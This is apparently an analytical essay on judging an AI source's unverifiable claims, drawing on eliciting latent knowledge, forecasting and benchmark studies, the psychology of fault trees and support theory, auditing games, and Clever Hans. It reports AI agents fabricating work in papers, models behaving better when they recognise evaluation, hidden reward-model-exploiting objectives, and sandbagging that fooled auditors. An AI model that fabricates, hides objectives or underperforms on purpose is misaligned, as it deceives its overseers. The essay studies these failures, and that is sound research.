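In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Many of these actions are too complicated for humans to follow, so they train another part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on simple cases, where they are confident of the answer.

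Two different reporters would get all of these training questions right. A *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the camera footage. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake that looks identical on camera, the direct translator will report that the diamond is gone and the human simulator will report that it is safe. In the simple cases, a person watching the footage would be right, so the two reporters give the same answers. If the people marking the answers ever make a mistake, training will favour the human simulator, because it makes the same mistake.

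A human simulator could have done better than the leading specialists, so the chemists cannot rule one out on that ground. It can use everything the system predicts about an experiment to work out what the instruments will show, then answer with what chemists will conclude from the readings rather than what they believe now. Its checked claims will therefore be true whenever the experiment leads the chemists to the truth. There will be no experiment on the gas for forty years, so on that question it will give whatever answer the chemists would find convincing without one. That answer may well be true, but only because the chemists' own judgement was good, and people consult a superhuman source for the cases where their own judgement is poor.

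Christiano and colleagues presented the human simulator as a possibility and did not claim to have found one. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, describes a more recent result that is at least suggestive. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 scientific papers, in fields including computational chemistry and materials science. Scientists at US national laboratories chose the research directions and set conditions that a good paper would have to meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper reported work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

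An agent that had learned to produce whatever readers accept might write papers like these, but so might a careless one. These papers also failed their test, whereas the human simulator is supposed to explain a success. Still, the result shows how much depends on what the checkers look at, since someone who read only the papers could have missed the invented work. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly warns against relying on an automated reviewer alone, and reports that reviews that considered the artefacts behind AI-written papers revealed three kinds of failure.

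### Seen answers and shortcuts

If the AI succeeded because the answers were in its training data, it would be right about anything else that the data covered. But the data could not have included the answer to a question that nobody has answered yet, so the AI's success would be no reason to believe its claim about that question.

The chemists hoped to rule this out by writing questions whose answers had never appeared in print. The Erdős problems show how hard it is to know whether an answer has been published. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study in which AI screened 700 of the problems that a public database listed as open, and human experts evaluated the results. Of the 13 problems the study counted as addressed, five received seemingly new solutions and eight already had solutions in the literature. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab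 Sawhney and Mark Sellke report published solutions to ten more problems that the database had not marked as solved. Liu mentions another that was a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. People who knew the subject well had thought these questions were unanswered, so if a system had repeated an old solution from its training data, they might have thought it had solved an open problem.

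Tests of forecasting have the same weakness. If you ask a recent model who will win the 2022 football World Cup, it will name Argentina with near certainty, because its training data covers the final. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindcast* that a test on past events can therefore reward memory rather than foresight. They used models that predated the events and gave them only Reddit posts written before a chosen date. The posts still improved the forecasts of eight of the nine models, mainly for events that Reddit users had discussed in advance. A model's success at forecasting can therefore be partly genuine, but only a test that excludes the answers can show this.

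A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the test questions but isn't the reason it's right. Suppose chemists seldom ask about pairs of compounds that don't react. A source that leaned towards predicting a reaction would do slightly better on their test, but it might also predict that two compounds will produce a poisonous gas when they wouldn't react at all. A source that uses a shortcut will be right about an unchecked claim only if the shortcut still works for that claim.

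A test question can also help the source by supplying the facts that matter. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) used 181 medical cases that an AI model had diagnosed correctly when it saw the whole record. When the model saw three facts that the researchers had ranked with hindsight, it got 133 cases right (73%). When it had to choose which three facts to ask for, it got 60 right (33%). Such help could mislead the chemists in much the same way as a shortcut, though it isn't strictly one. Their questions would normally state the relevant temperature and solvent, but for the warehouses the source had to decide for itself whether damp, rust or packaging mattered.

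Examining a system's internals may not reveal a shortcut, because the tools for doing so can rely on shortcuts too. Researchers train probes to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it represents a statement as true. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, reports a 2025 argument by Herrmann and Levinstein that probes trained only for accuracy can't distinguish truth from properties that coincide with it in tidy datasets. For example, a probe might learn to detect whether most people would accept a statement, which would make a human simulator look honest.

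### Recognising a test

A source might give its best answers only when it recognises a test. Its checked claims would be right, and its other claims could range from slightly careless to deliberately false, depending on why its behaviour changes. Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that the chemists can't detect this by running more tests that the source recognises.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues gave models extra training on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often in safety tests, which suggests that awareness of evaluation can make a model look safer than it is. The effect on factual accuracy, which the experiment didn't measure, may be different, because a model can choose to refuse more requests when it is watched but can't gain knowledge of chemistry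 that way. If a model passed a hard chemistry test without cheating, it knows the chemistry in that test, though it may not use and report this knowledge elsewhere.

If the chemists ask about the gas in the same format as the other 1,000 questions, a source like this might mistake the question for a test and answer it properly, or it might notice that nobody can check the answer for forty years.

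### Claims that people settled later

One way to choose between these explanations is to score a source separately on claims that people can check at once and claims they can settle only later. *RAP* (2026) does something close to this, with 1,080 questions about how much attention different areas of research will attract. Models judged the state of a field at a cut-off date and also forecast what would happen afterwards. In one analysis, the researchers compared the accuracy of each model's forecasts with the accuracy it would have had by repeating its judgement of the present. Forecasting improved one model's accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points, but the other three models' by only about one point or less.

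So three of the four models provided little information about the future beyond what they provided about the present. The future is harder for everyone to predict, so this doesn't show that training made them good only where someone could check. A fair comparison would need questions about the future that were no harder than those about the present, and it is difficult to know how hard a question is before anyone has answered it.

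Mathematicians have also graded AI claims after the fact. In February 2026, eleven of them released ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from their own current research. Liu reports that expert reviewers judged about five of an OpenAI model's solutions correct. A majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia. Seven months earlier, an OpenAI model had earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. The models and problems differed, so the lower score on the lemmas is weak evidence about what happens when an easy check is missing. But the Olympiad score was a poor guide to how many of the research proofs would be right.

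A much larger release followed in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, after its model had attempted about 4,000. Liu reports that about half the manuscripts were unverified at the time. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three for errors in less than 24 hours, and Liu adds that it revised fourteen others within days. Those seventeen are about 2% of the total, but they include only mistakes that someone noticed quickly, so 2% is not an error rate for the whole release. OSVerify, a checking system that Liu describes, found mistakes that the company's own model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, but those 11 weren't a random sample, so they don't give an error rate either. If experts checked random samples from the verified and unverified halves, the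 difference in error rates would be the kind of evidence the chemists need.

### Trust when the list may be incomplete

The explanations listed so far are only those that somebody has thought of. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a real AI model "may use other algorithms we can't think of". Their research method is to look for a way of training an honest reporter for which they can't find a counterexample, despite trying hard. Failing to find a counterexample would be good evidence that none exists only if their search was likely to find any that did.

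A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an unlisted explanation can matter. Suppose the chemists have ruled out luck, prior exposure to the answers, shortcuts and recognition of tests. They weight each remaining explanation by how probable they think it is after the perfect score, and reserve some weight for the catch-all hypothesis, shown in the table as "something unlisted". They then estimate the chance that the claim about the gas is true under each listed explanation.

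| Explanation | Weight | Chance the claim is true | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows and reports | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Good only where checked | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Says what checkers accept | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Something unlisted | 0.1 | Unknown | Between 0 and 0.1 |

The probability that the claim is true is the sum of the last column. The listed explanations contribute 0.74. The chemists' trust in the claim should therefore lie between 0.74, if the claim is certainly false under the unlisted explanation, and 0.84, if it is certainly true under that explanation.

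Now suppose they are less confident in their list and raise the unlisted weight to 0.4. The other weights have to shrink in proportion, to 0.4, 0.133 and 0.067, so the listed explanations now contribute only 0.49. The unlisted explanation can add anything from nothing to 0.4, which puts trust between 0.49 and 0.89. In both cases the width of the range equals the unlisted weight. In general, if w is the unlisted weight, u is the unknown chance that the claim is true under the unlisted explanation, and a is the average chance under the listed ones, then

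trust = (1 − w)a + wu

As u goes from 0 to 1, trust rises by exactly w. The average a stays at about 0.82 in this example, because scaling the listed weights down by the same factor doesn't change it.

None of the studies above measured the chances in the table, so those are guesses too. If the chance under "good only where checked" were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the first range would fall to between 0.66 and 0.76. But the chemists can at least discuss that chance, because they know what the explanation is.

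A wide range doesn't always matter for a decision. If emptying the warehouses would cost a tenth as much as the harm from the gas, it is worth doing when the claim has more than about a 10% chance of being true, and both ranges are far above that. But if the same ranges applied to the catalyst, a company that would build an ammonia plant only if it were at least 80% sure of the catalyst couldn't decide, because both ranges include 80%.

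Asking the source more laboratory questions won't narrow the range if every explanation predicts the same success on them. Suppose each explanation, including the unlisted one, gives the source a 99% chance of getting the next question right. After a right answer, the chemists use Bayes' theorem to multiply each weight by 0.99, then divide by the total, which is also 0.99, so that the weights again add up to 1. The weight of "knows and reports" goes from 0.6 to 0.594 and back to 0.6, and the other weights also return to their earlier values. Another thousand right answers would also leave the weights unchanged. The early questions were useful because a source relying on luck or memorised answers would probably have made mistakes, and this one didn't. The explanations that still have much weight all predict success on questions like these.

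A different kind of check could change the weights. Suppose the chemists find an abandoned store where two other compounds have sat together for forty years, and the source has already made a claim about them. Suppose the table's probabilities for each explanation also apply to this claim. If it proves true, the weight of "knows and reports" rises from 0.6 to between 0.68 and 0.77, depending on u. If it proves false, the weight falls to between 0.12 and 0.19. The chemists learn more from one such check than from another thousand laboratory questions, because the explanations give different probabilities for its result.

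### Harmful and harmless omissions

The claim about the gas can be true even if the chemists have missed the real explanation for the system's success. Suppose the system had found a fast way to solve the equations of quantum mechanics, accurate for every molecule, that no chemist had imagined. The chemists would be right to believe its claims even though they were wrong about how it worked. In the calculation, an unlisted explanation lowers trust only if u is below the average for the listed explanations, about 0.82, and raises it if u is higher.

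Suppose instead that the developers had secretly connected the system to a robotic laboratory, which ran each reaction before the system answered. The chemists could still safely believe its claims about any untested reaction that the robots could run. But the robots could not wait forty years or use a catalyst that nobody knows how to make, so for those two claims, failing to think of the laboratory would be harmful. Whether a missing explanation is harmful depends on the claim as well as the explanation.

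How low u could go also depends on how specific the claim is. A source that knows nothing about a subject will still answer evenly balanced yes-or-no questions correctly about half the time. To do much worse, it would have to be deceptive or systematically wrong. But if the same source names one gas out of hundreds, its claim is almost certainly false through ignorance alone.

There are arguments on both sides about which kind of omission is more common. A source that answers 1,000 varied and difficult questions correctly probably knows something real about chemistry, and real knowledge usually extends somewhat beyond the cases that revealed it. This suggests that many of the missing explanations are harmless, at least for claims close to the ones the chemists have checked. On the other hand, developers can correct only the failures they see. They will notice and change a system that gets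 laboratory questions wrong, but they have no reason to change one that is wrong only about what happens after forty years. Among systems with perfect scores, faults of that second kind will therefore be more common than faults that show up in a laboratory.

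## How many of the possible explanations people think of

The chemists' trust in the claim about the gas depends partly on how much weight they give to explanations that aren't on their list. They guessed 0.1 in one calculation and 0.4 in another. Psychologists have studied how well people make such guesses, in experiments where the experimenter knows what the participants might miss.

### Reasons why a car won't start

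A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one that showed why a car might not start. The tree had six named branches, with more specific causes under them, and a seventh branch for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. One group saw the whole tree, and two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed, so any failure on those branches now belonged under "all other problems".

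| Branch | Whole tree (93 people) | Starter, ignition and vandalism removed (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | – |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | – |
| Ignition system | 14% | – | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | – |
| Vandalism | 5% | – | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 8% | 47% | 61% |

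The last row is the sum of the first group's estimates for the removed branches and for "all other problems". The people who saw the shorter trees gave that category only about a third of what they should have.

Even those figures overstate how much people allowed for the removed branches. If they had completely forgotten those branches and simply scaled up the rest to make 100, "all other problems" would have risen from 8% to 13% in one group and 17% in the other. The actual estimates were 14% and 23%, so the missing branches had very little influence on what people wrote down. Yet these people knew that cars have ignition systems, and would have agreed at once that a faulty one can stop a car from starting.

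Fischhoff and his colleagues repeated the experiment with experienced car mechanics, who had years of feedback on the subject. The mechanics did better, but when three branches were missing, their estimate for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have.

If the chemists' weight of 0.1 for unlisted explanations is too low by the same factor as the students' estimates, it should be about 0.3. Their trust in the claim about the gas would then lie between 0.58 and 0.88, instead of 0.74 and 0.84. Nobody knows whether the factor carries over from cars to AI systems, but the experiment suggests that such weights are likely to be too low.

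One objection is that the participants may have reasonably assumed that an official-looking diagram of why cars don't start would not leave out the ignition. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. One was that people did not think of the missing causes. The other was that they were unsure which branch a cause belonged to, so they put some causes from the removed branches under the remaining ones. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and observed separately how people thought of causes and how they sorted them. They concluded that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that unclear branches can add to it. The chemists wrote their own list, so they are not trusting an expert's, but they can also fail to think of causes.

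### When people write the list themselves

Participants in the fault-tree experiment saw a list that someone else had shortened. In Mehle (1980), *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, experts and novices instead produced their own explanations for a car's symptoms while thinking aloud, then estimated the probability that their set contained the right one. Both groups had trouble producing complete sets, and both overestimated that probability.

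Mehle belonged to a University of Oklahoma group that studied this problem for the US Navy. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) reports on three years of the group's work. In one task, people had to work out a student's main subject from a few of the student's courses. This task has an advantage over most questions about explanation, because university records show which subjects fit those courses and how often. People tended to list too few subjects and to overestimate the probability that their lists included the right one.

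The same group studied how people think of possible actions. According to *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, college students working on realistic problems rarely came up with all the actions worth considering, and several studies replicated this. In one experiment, researchers offered substantial sums of money for better performance. The students did not produce more or better ideas, which suggests that laziness was not the main problem. If so, telling the chemists that a lot depends on their list may not make it much longer.

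People often fail to think of things that they recognise as relevant when shown them. In 2008, Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney asked people to write down everything that mattered to them in an important decision, then showed them a longer list. Participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they now called relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as the ones they had written down. The study tested objectives rather than explanations, but the omissions are surprising because people know their own objectives at least as well as anyone else does.

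This kind of omission is encouraging because people recognize that the missing item belongs on the list as soon as someone mentions it. But it is also hard for people to notice on their own, since their list may feel finished only because nothing more is coming to mind.

Experts can also all miss the same thing. In *Risk*, a guide to public controversies about hazards, Fischhoff suggests that journalists worried about what the experts don't know should talk to several with very different backgrounds. He adds that such a mix can be hard to find, and that the available experts may all have the same limits of perspective. The experiments with individual students and mechanics cannot measure these shared gaps, because other people with ordinary knowledge could supply the missing items.

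### Support theory

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers a general account of why people give too little weight to unlisted possibilities. It proposes that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a description seems better supported by the evidence when it names the possibilities it includes. People can therefore assign different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, whereas in standard probability theory the probability would be the same.

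Write s(A) for the support that someone finds for description A. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Now suppose that B covers several possibilities, B₁ and B₂, without naming them. The theory's main assumption is that

s(B) ≤ s(B₁) + s(B₂)

People usually find less support for "some other cause" than they would find in total for the same causes if each were named. Naming the causes reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and makes them pay more attention to the ones they remembered.

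Suppose the chemists find six units of support for the explanation that the source knows chemistry and reports what it knows. Four other explanations would each get one unit if someone named them. With all four on the list, the chemists judge the first explanation 60% likely (6/10). If they lump the four together as "something else" and give that only 1.5 units, the judged probability rises to 80% (6/7.5), even though the evidence is the same.

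In one of Tversky and Koehler's examples, 120 Stanford students judged the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a certain cause. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave it 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

The same thing happens with doctors. In 1995, Donald Redelmeier and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. One group judged the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. Another group's list also named three more diagnoses, all of which the doctors would have known, and "none of the above" covered whatever remained. This group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together they covered exactly the same possibilities as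 the first group's "none of the above".

Support theory also predicts the fault-tree results. Without its own branch, the ignition system became an unnamed part of "all other problems" and lost most of its support. Fischhoff and his colleagues had also found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important.

Naming more possibilities does not always make people's estimates more accurate, however. The students in the study of deaths put "unnatural causes" at 32% when they judged the category as a whole, but at a total of 53% when they judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. The true figure was about 8%, so the longer list raised an estimate that was already too high. An AI researcher who spends an afternoon describing twenty ways a system might deceive people could similarly come to think deception more likely than it is.

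Tversky and Koehler also found that these distortions are stronger when the evidence is compatible with many of the possibilities. The chemists face this problem because a perfect score fits every explanation they still take seriously. Each explanation looks well supported when they consider it alone, but "something else" doesn't get the same boost. The distortions are weaker when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities, so the chemists might do a little better if they imagined 100 AI systems with perfect scores and estimated how many succeeded for some reason not on the list. That would not be enough, though, because Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people about 100 times a car failed to start, and people still neglected the missing branches.

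Support theory mostly concerns possibilities that people could name if they thought of them. An explanation that nobody has ever thought of can only be described as "something else", which no one can unpack into specific possibilities. The experiments don't directly measure how much weight people would give to such explanations, but people who neglect the ignition system when it isn't listed probably also give too little weight to explanations they couldn't have listed.

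### Asking people what they don't know

If people neglect what is missing, asking them about it may help. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) tested this with general-knowledge questions. It measured overconfidence as the difference between a person's average confidence and the percentage of questions they got right.

In the first study, 134 students answered questions with two possible answers and gave reasons for their confidence. Those who mentioned more missing information were less overconfident. They may have mentioned it because they already felt unsure, so the next study randomly assigned people different instructions. The 254 participants answered eight questions with four possible answers each. Before stating their confidence, some listed two reasons for an answer they had rejected, and others listed two pieces of missing information that would help them decide.

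| Instruction | Average confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Give reasons for another answer | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Name missing information | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

Naming missing information reduced overconfidence by 8 points. Only about half of this reduction came from lower confidence. The rest came from a higher proportion of right answers, but that increase was small enough that it could be due to chance. People who argued for another answer were just as confident as those with no instruction, but they got more answers right, perhaps because some of them noticed that the other answer was better.

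A third study tested the two instructions on 250 older people, with questions drawn at random from a very large pool. Each person answered ten questions without an instruction and then ten with one of the two. Naming missing information reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8, while arguing for another answer reduced it from 4.5 to 3.4. On topics where people were usually overconfident, naming missing information cut the error from 15.3 points to 6.8, but it made little difference on other topics.

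The main result was replicated in a new sample, although the same team ran both studies. The evidence that one instruction works better than the other is weaker, because the difference between the two reductions in overconfidence was not statistically significant in the third study. The questions with an instruction also always came second, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to both reductions.

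A more important limitation for the chemists is that every question came with a list of possible answers that always included the right one. People lacked evidence for choosing it. Walters and colleagues therefore showed that people can become more realistic about missing evidence, but did not show that they can become more realistic about missing explanations.

Walters and colleagues distinguish *retrievable* unknowns from *unretrievable* ones. An intelligence analyst judging whether a country has nuclear weapons may forget to ask whether it has enriched uranium. This unknown is retrievable if the analyst knows why uranium matters, because a prompt can bring it to mind. For someone who has never learned that uranium matters, it is unretrievable, and no prompt will help until somebody teaches them. Walters and colleagues expect their method to work only for people with enough expertise to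 recognise what is missing.

Most of the explanations that people missed in this section so far were ones they could have recalled. Students know about ignition systems, and doctors know about appendicitis. But if nobody has thought of an explanation, even the most expert evaluators may be unable to recall it.

### Conjuring tricks presented as AI

A 2024 study more closely resembled the situation of people judging an AI. Twenty-one students watched magic tricks that the experimenters presented as the work of an AI, and came up with explanations for what they had seen.

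A conjuring trick suits this kind of experiment because the performer knows how it works, so the experimenter can compare the audience's explanations with the real one. It is also a harder test than a fault tree for a car that won't start, because conjurors choose their methods so that the audience won't think of them. People at an ordinary magic show know that there is a secret they have missed, but someone who believes that an AI produced the effect already has an explanation and may stop looking for another. The AI label also leads them to think about data and algorithms, when the real cause may be a marked card.

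With only 21 students, the study gives rough estimates of how often people think of something. An explanation that none of them gave could still occur to as many as 13% of similar students. A conjuror's secret is also deliberately hidden, so it should be harder to guess than a cause of an AI's success that nobody is trying to hide. A failure to guess the trick would therefore not show that evaluators usually miss the reason for an AI's success.

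### Auditing games

AI researchers have also run experiments of this kind on real language models. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find out what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, described a game like this in the 2025 paper "Auditing language models for hidden objectives". The flaw concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They then trained the model to exploit some of these mistakes, and it also exploited others that they had never rewarded it for exploiting. Its hidden objective was therefore quite general. It was to do whatever the model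 believed reward models would score highly.

To win, a team had to find the objective that explained the chocolate, which was only a symptom. Four teams had three days to do this. The three with access to the model's internal workings and training data all succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

The successful teams provoked the model into revealing behaviour, searched its training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Access to the data helped greatly because it included the invented documents about reward models, so a team that searched for the right subject could read about the supposed mistakes directly. In most audits of real systems, no document describes the flaw.

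Anthropic then built AI agents to do the auditing. In July 2025 it reported that an agent working alone on the same model found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42%. In October 2025 the company released Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another in simulated conversations and a third grades the results. In a pilot, researchers used it to test 14 leading models with 111 instructions describing situations to explore. Petri can explore far more situations than human testers can, but people wrote the instructions and chose what the grader should look for, so the search still began with what people had thought of.

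AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues released in 2026, contains 56 models because studying a single flawed model reveals little about flaws in general. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and does not disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools and did best with those that used other AI models to write a wide variety of questions for the suspect model. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent, apparently because it could not make good use of what they revealed.

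The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It found behaviours more easily when the researchers had taught them through invented documents than through examples of the behaviour itself. Further training to keep the model from confessing made the behaviours harder to find. So the same flaw can be easy or hard to find, and a success rate partly reflects the method of planting it.

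Auditors can also fail after they have thought of the right explanation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions. A second team knew it was looking for deliberate underperformance but could not reliably identify those models, which had learned to imitate a weaker model convincingly. Further training on a single correct example consistently brought out their full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

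That failure had nothing to do with imagination. A team can fail in an auditing game because it never thought of the flaw, or because it thought of the flaw but couldn't confirm it. Only the first kind of failure involves an unconceived alternative, and a success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

### From a success rate to the sensitivity of a search

Dellsén's formula requires knowing how sensitive a search is, which people can seldom measure. An auditing game seems to solve this problem, because the people who planted the flaw know what the auditors missed.

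Three successes in four attempts suggest a sensitivity of 0.75. If there is a 20% chance beforehand that a model has no hidden flaw, a search with that sensitivity that finds nothing raises the chance to 50%. But with only four teams, standard statistical methods allow a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, which would put the chance of no hidden flaw after the search anywhere from 24% to 96%. The teams also had different levels of access, and the only attempt relevant to an outside evaluator who can only talk to the model was a failure.

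More games would narrow the range. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and an auditor who could think of one version of a behaviour could probably think of the others. For measuring what people can imagine, its sample size is therefore closer to 14 than to 56.

The formula also assumes that a search never finds a rival explanation where there is none. Auditors can easily make this mistake, especially in a game, where they know there is something to find. An auditor who always names some flaw will sometimes be right, but will also report a flaw in every honest model. To estimate how reliable auditors are, researchers need to include models with nothing wrong with them, as the sandbagging game did.

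Knowing that there is a flaw also makes auditors keep looking when they run out of ideas, as people in the fault-tree experiment would if they were told that three branches were missing. The chemists, by contrast, have to decide for themselves when to stop.

Planted flaws may also leave unusual traces. In 2025, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues studied models that developers had trained further on a narrow subject. They compared each model's internal activity on the first few words of unrelated text before and after this training. The difference was often enough to reveal what the training had been about. Mixing ordinary text into the training largely removed the trace. A flaw that developed gradually over a model's whole training might never have left such a trace.

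A planted flaw isn't always easier to find than a natural one. Researchers often train the models in these games to conceal the flaw, while a natural flaw may not be concealed. A natural flaw may also show up in millions of conversations, where many people have a chance to notice it.

A planted flaw is easier for auditors to guess because somebody has already thought of it, and better training methods can't change that. The people who plant flaws and the people who look for them tend to read the same papers and worry about the same dangers. Both groups would readily think of a hidden loyalty to one country, for example, because it is an obvious danger. Auditing games therefore measure how often one group of researchers thinks of something that a similar group has already thought of.

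A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let c be the share of natural flaws that researchers could have thought of planting. Let s₁ be the auditors' success rate on flaws of that kind, and s₂ their success rate on the rest. The sensitivity of their search for natural flaws is then

s = c s₁ + (1 − c) s₂

If the games show that s₁ is 0.75, but c is 0.5 and s₂ is only 0.1, the overall sensitivity is about 0.43. An empty search then raises the chance that the model has no flaw from 20% to 30%, whereas an overall sensitivity of 0.75 would raise it to 50%. More games would make the estimate of s₁ more precise but wouldn't help estimate c or s₂, because nobody can plant a flaw without first thinking of it. Estimating those two numbers requires flaws that arose by accident and that somebody eventually noticed.

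## Explanations of success that were found late

In 1904, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to have learned arithmetic, and thirteen investigators failed to find out how he did it. Nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. To compare cases like this with the record behind Stanford's new induction, we need to know what people first believed about a surprising performer, what was later discovered, and how long that took. For the chemists, it would also matter whether the later explanation implied failure on untested cases.

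### Clever Hans

Mr von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching his horse Hans with a counting frame, placards and carrots. Hans answered mostly by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports that he also seemed able to tell the time, give the day of the week for a date, spell words using a numbered table of letters, and identify which note to remove from a discord. Von Osten charged no fee and let strangers ask the questions, and Hans sometimes answered them correctly when von Osten was away.

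Some visitors thought that Hans could reason, and others that he had an enormous memory. Many suspected that von Osten was signalling with his hat, his eyes or the hand that reached for the carrots. A few proposed body heat, electricity passing through the ground, or rays from the questioner's brain. Very few thought that a questioner might be signalling without knowing it.

In September 1904, thirteen men met to find out whether anyone was using tricks. They included a circus manager named Busch, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. While von Osten questioned his horse, Hans, Busch watched von Osten's behaviour as a whole and each of the other men watched one part of his body. Hans answered correctly and nobody saw a signal. The next day von Osten bent down behind another questioner, out of the horse's sight, and Hans still made very few mistakes. That was evidence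 against signals from von Osten, but the new questioner could also work out the answers, so the signals could have come from the new questioner instead.

The commission also tried a test in which the questioner did not know the answer. Schillings, a supporter of the horse, gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten, who had not heard the number, then came in and asked Hans to do a calculation with it. In five attempts, Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. Von Osten had warned that the horse might play a prank if he noticed his master's ignorance. The commission could also excuse the failure because Schillings had twice mistakenly told Hans to repeat the number for von Osten.

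In their report, the thirteen men ruled out both deliberate signals and unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". They recommended further investigation and took no position on whether Hans could think, but many readers thought they had declared that he could.

Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst then ran most of the experiments that solved the problem. He alternated between questions the questioner knew the answer to and questions the questioner didn't, so nobody could blame the failures on the horse's mood. For the addition test, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in Hans's ear, so that only the horse heard both numbers and could know the sum.

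| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word in a row | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans evidently needed help from someone who knew the answer. To find out which sense he used, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. An earlier series with smaller blinders had been much less clear, because in 39 of its 108 tests nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered round the edge. He got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted these doubtful tests as "not seen", and on that count Hans was right about half the time without seeing the questioner.

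Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and saw the signals. People leaned forward very slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst found that he made these movements himself without meaning to. Once he had learned to make them on purpose, he could get any answer out of Hans without asking a question.

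Stumpf announced the result on 9 December 1904, less than three months after the commission's report. He had already considered unintentional signals, but he expected something like a faint whisper through the nose. He could not believe that a horse would notice movements that a circus manager had missed. He had therefore thought of the general explanation but not the specific version of it. People had also known the best evidence for some time, which was that Hans did badly when the questioner did not know the answer. Von Osten explained this by saying that Hans lost respect for ignorant questioners.

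Hans did well on almost any question when he could see someone who knew the answer, and failed when he couldn't. This is worrying for anyone judging an AI. Hans was much like the human simulator, which reports what people would believe. A thousand more questions of the usual kind would have added to his reputation without revealing this pattern.

### Photographs of horses

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that machine-learning researchers call a model a Clever Hans, after the horse, when it relies on a shortcut.

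The best-known example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined an image classifier, a program that labels photographs by what they show. The classifier was good at recognising horses in a standard collection of pictures released in 2007. The researchers calculated which parts of each picture most influenced the label. In many of the horse pictures, the most influential part was a line of text in the corner giving the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this text. When the researchers removed it, the classifier often stopped recognising the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

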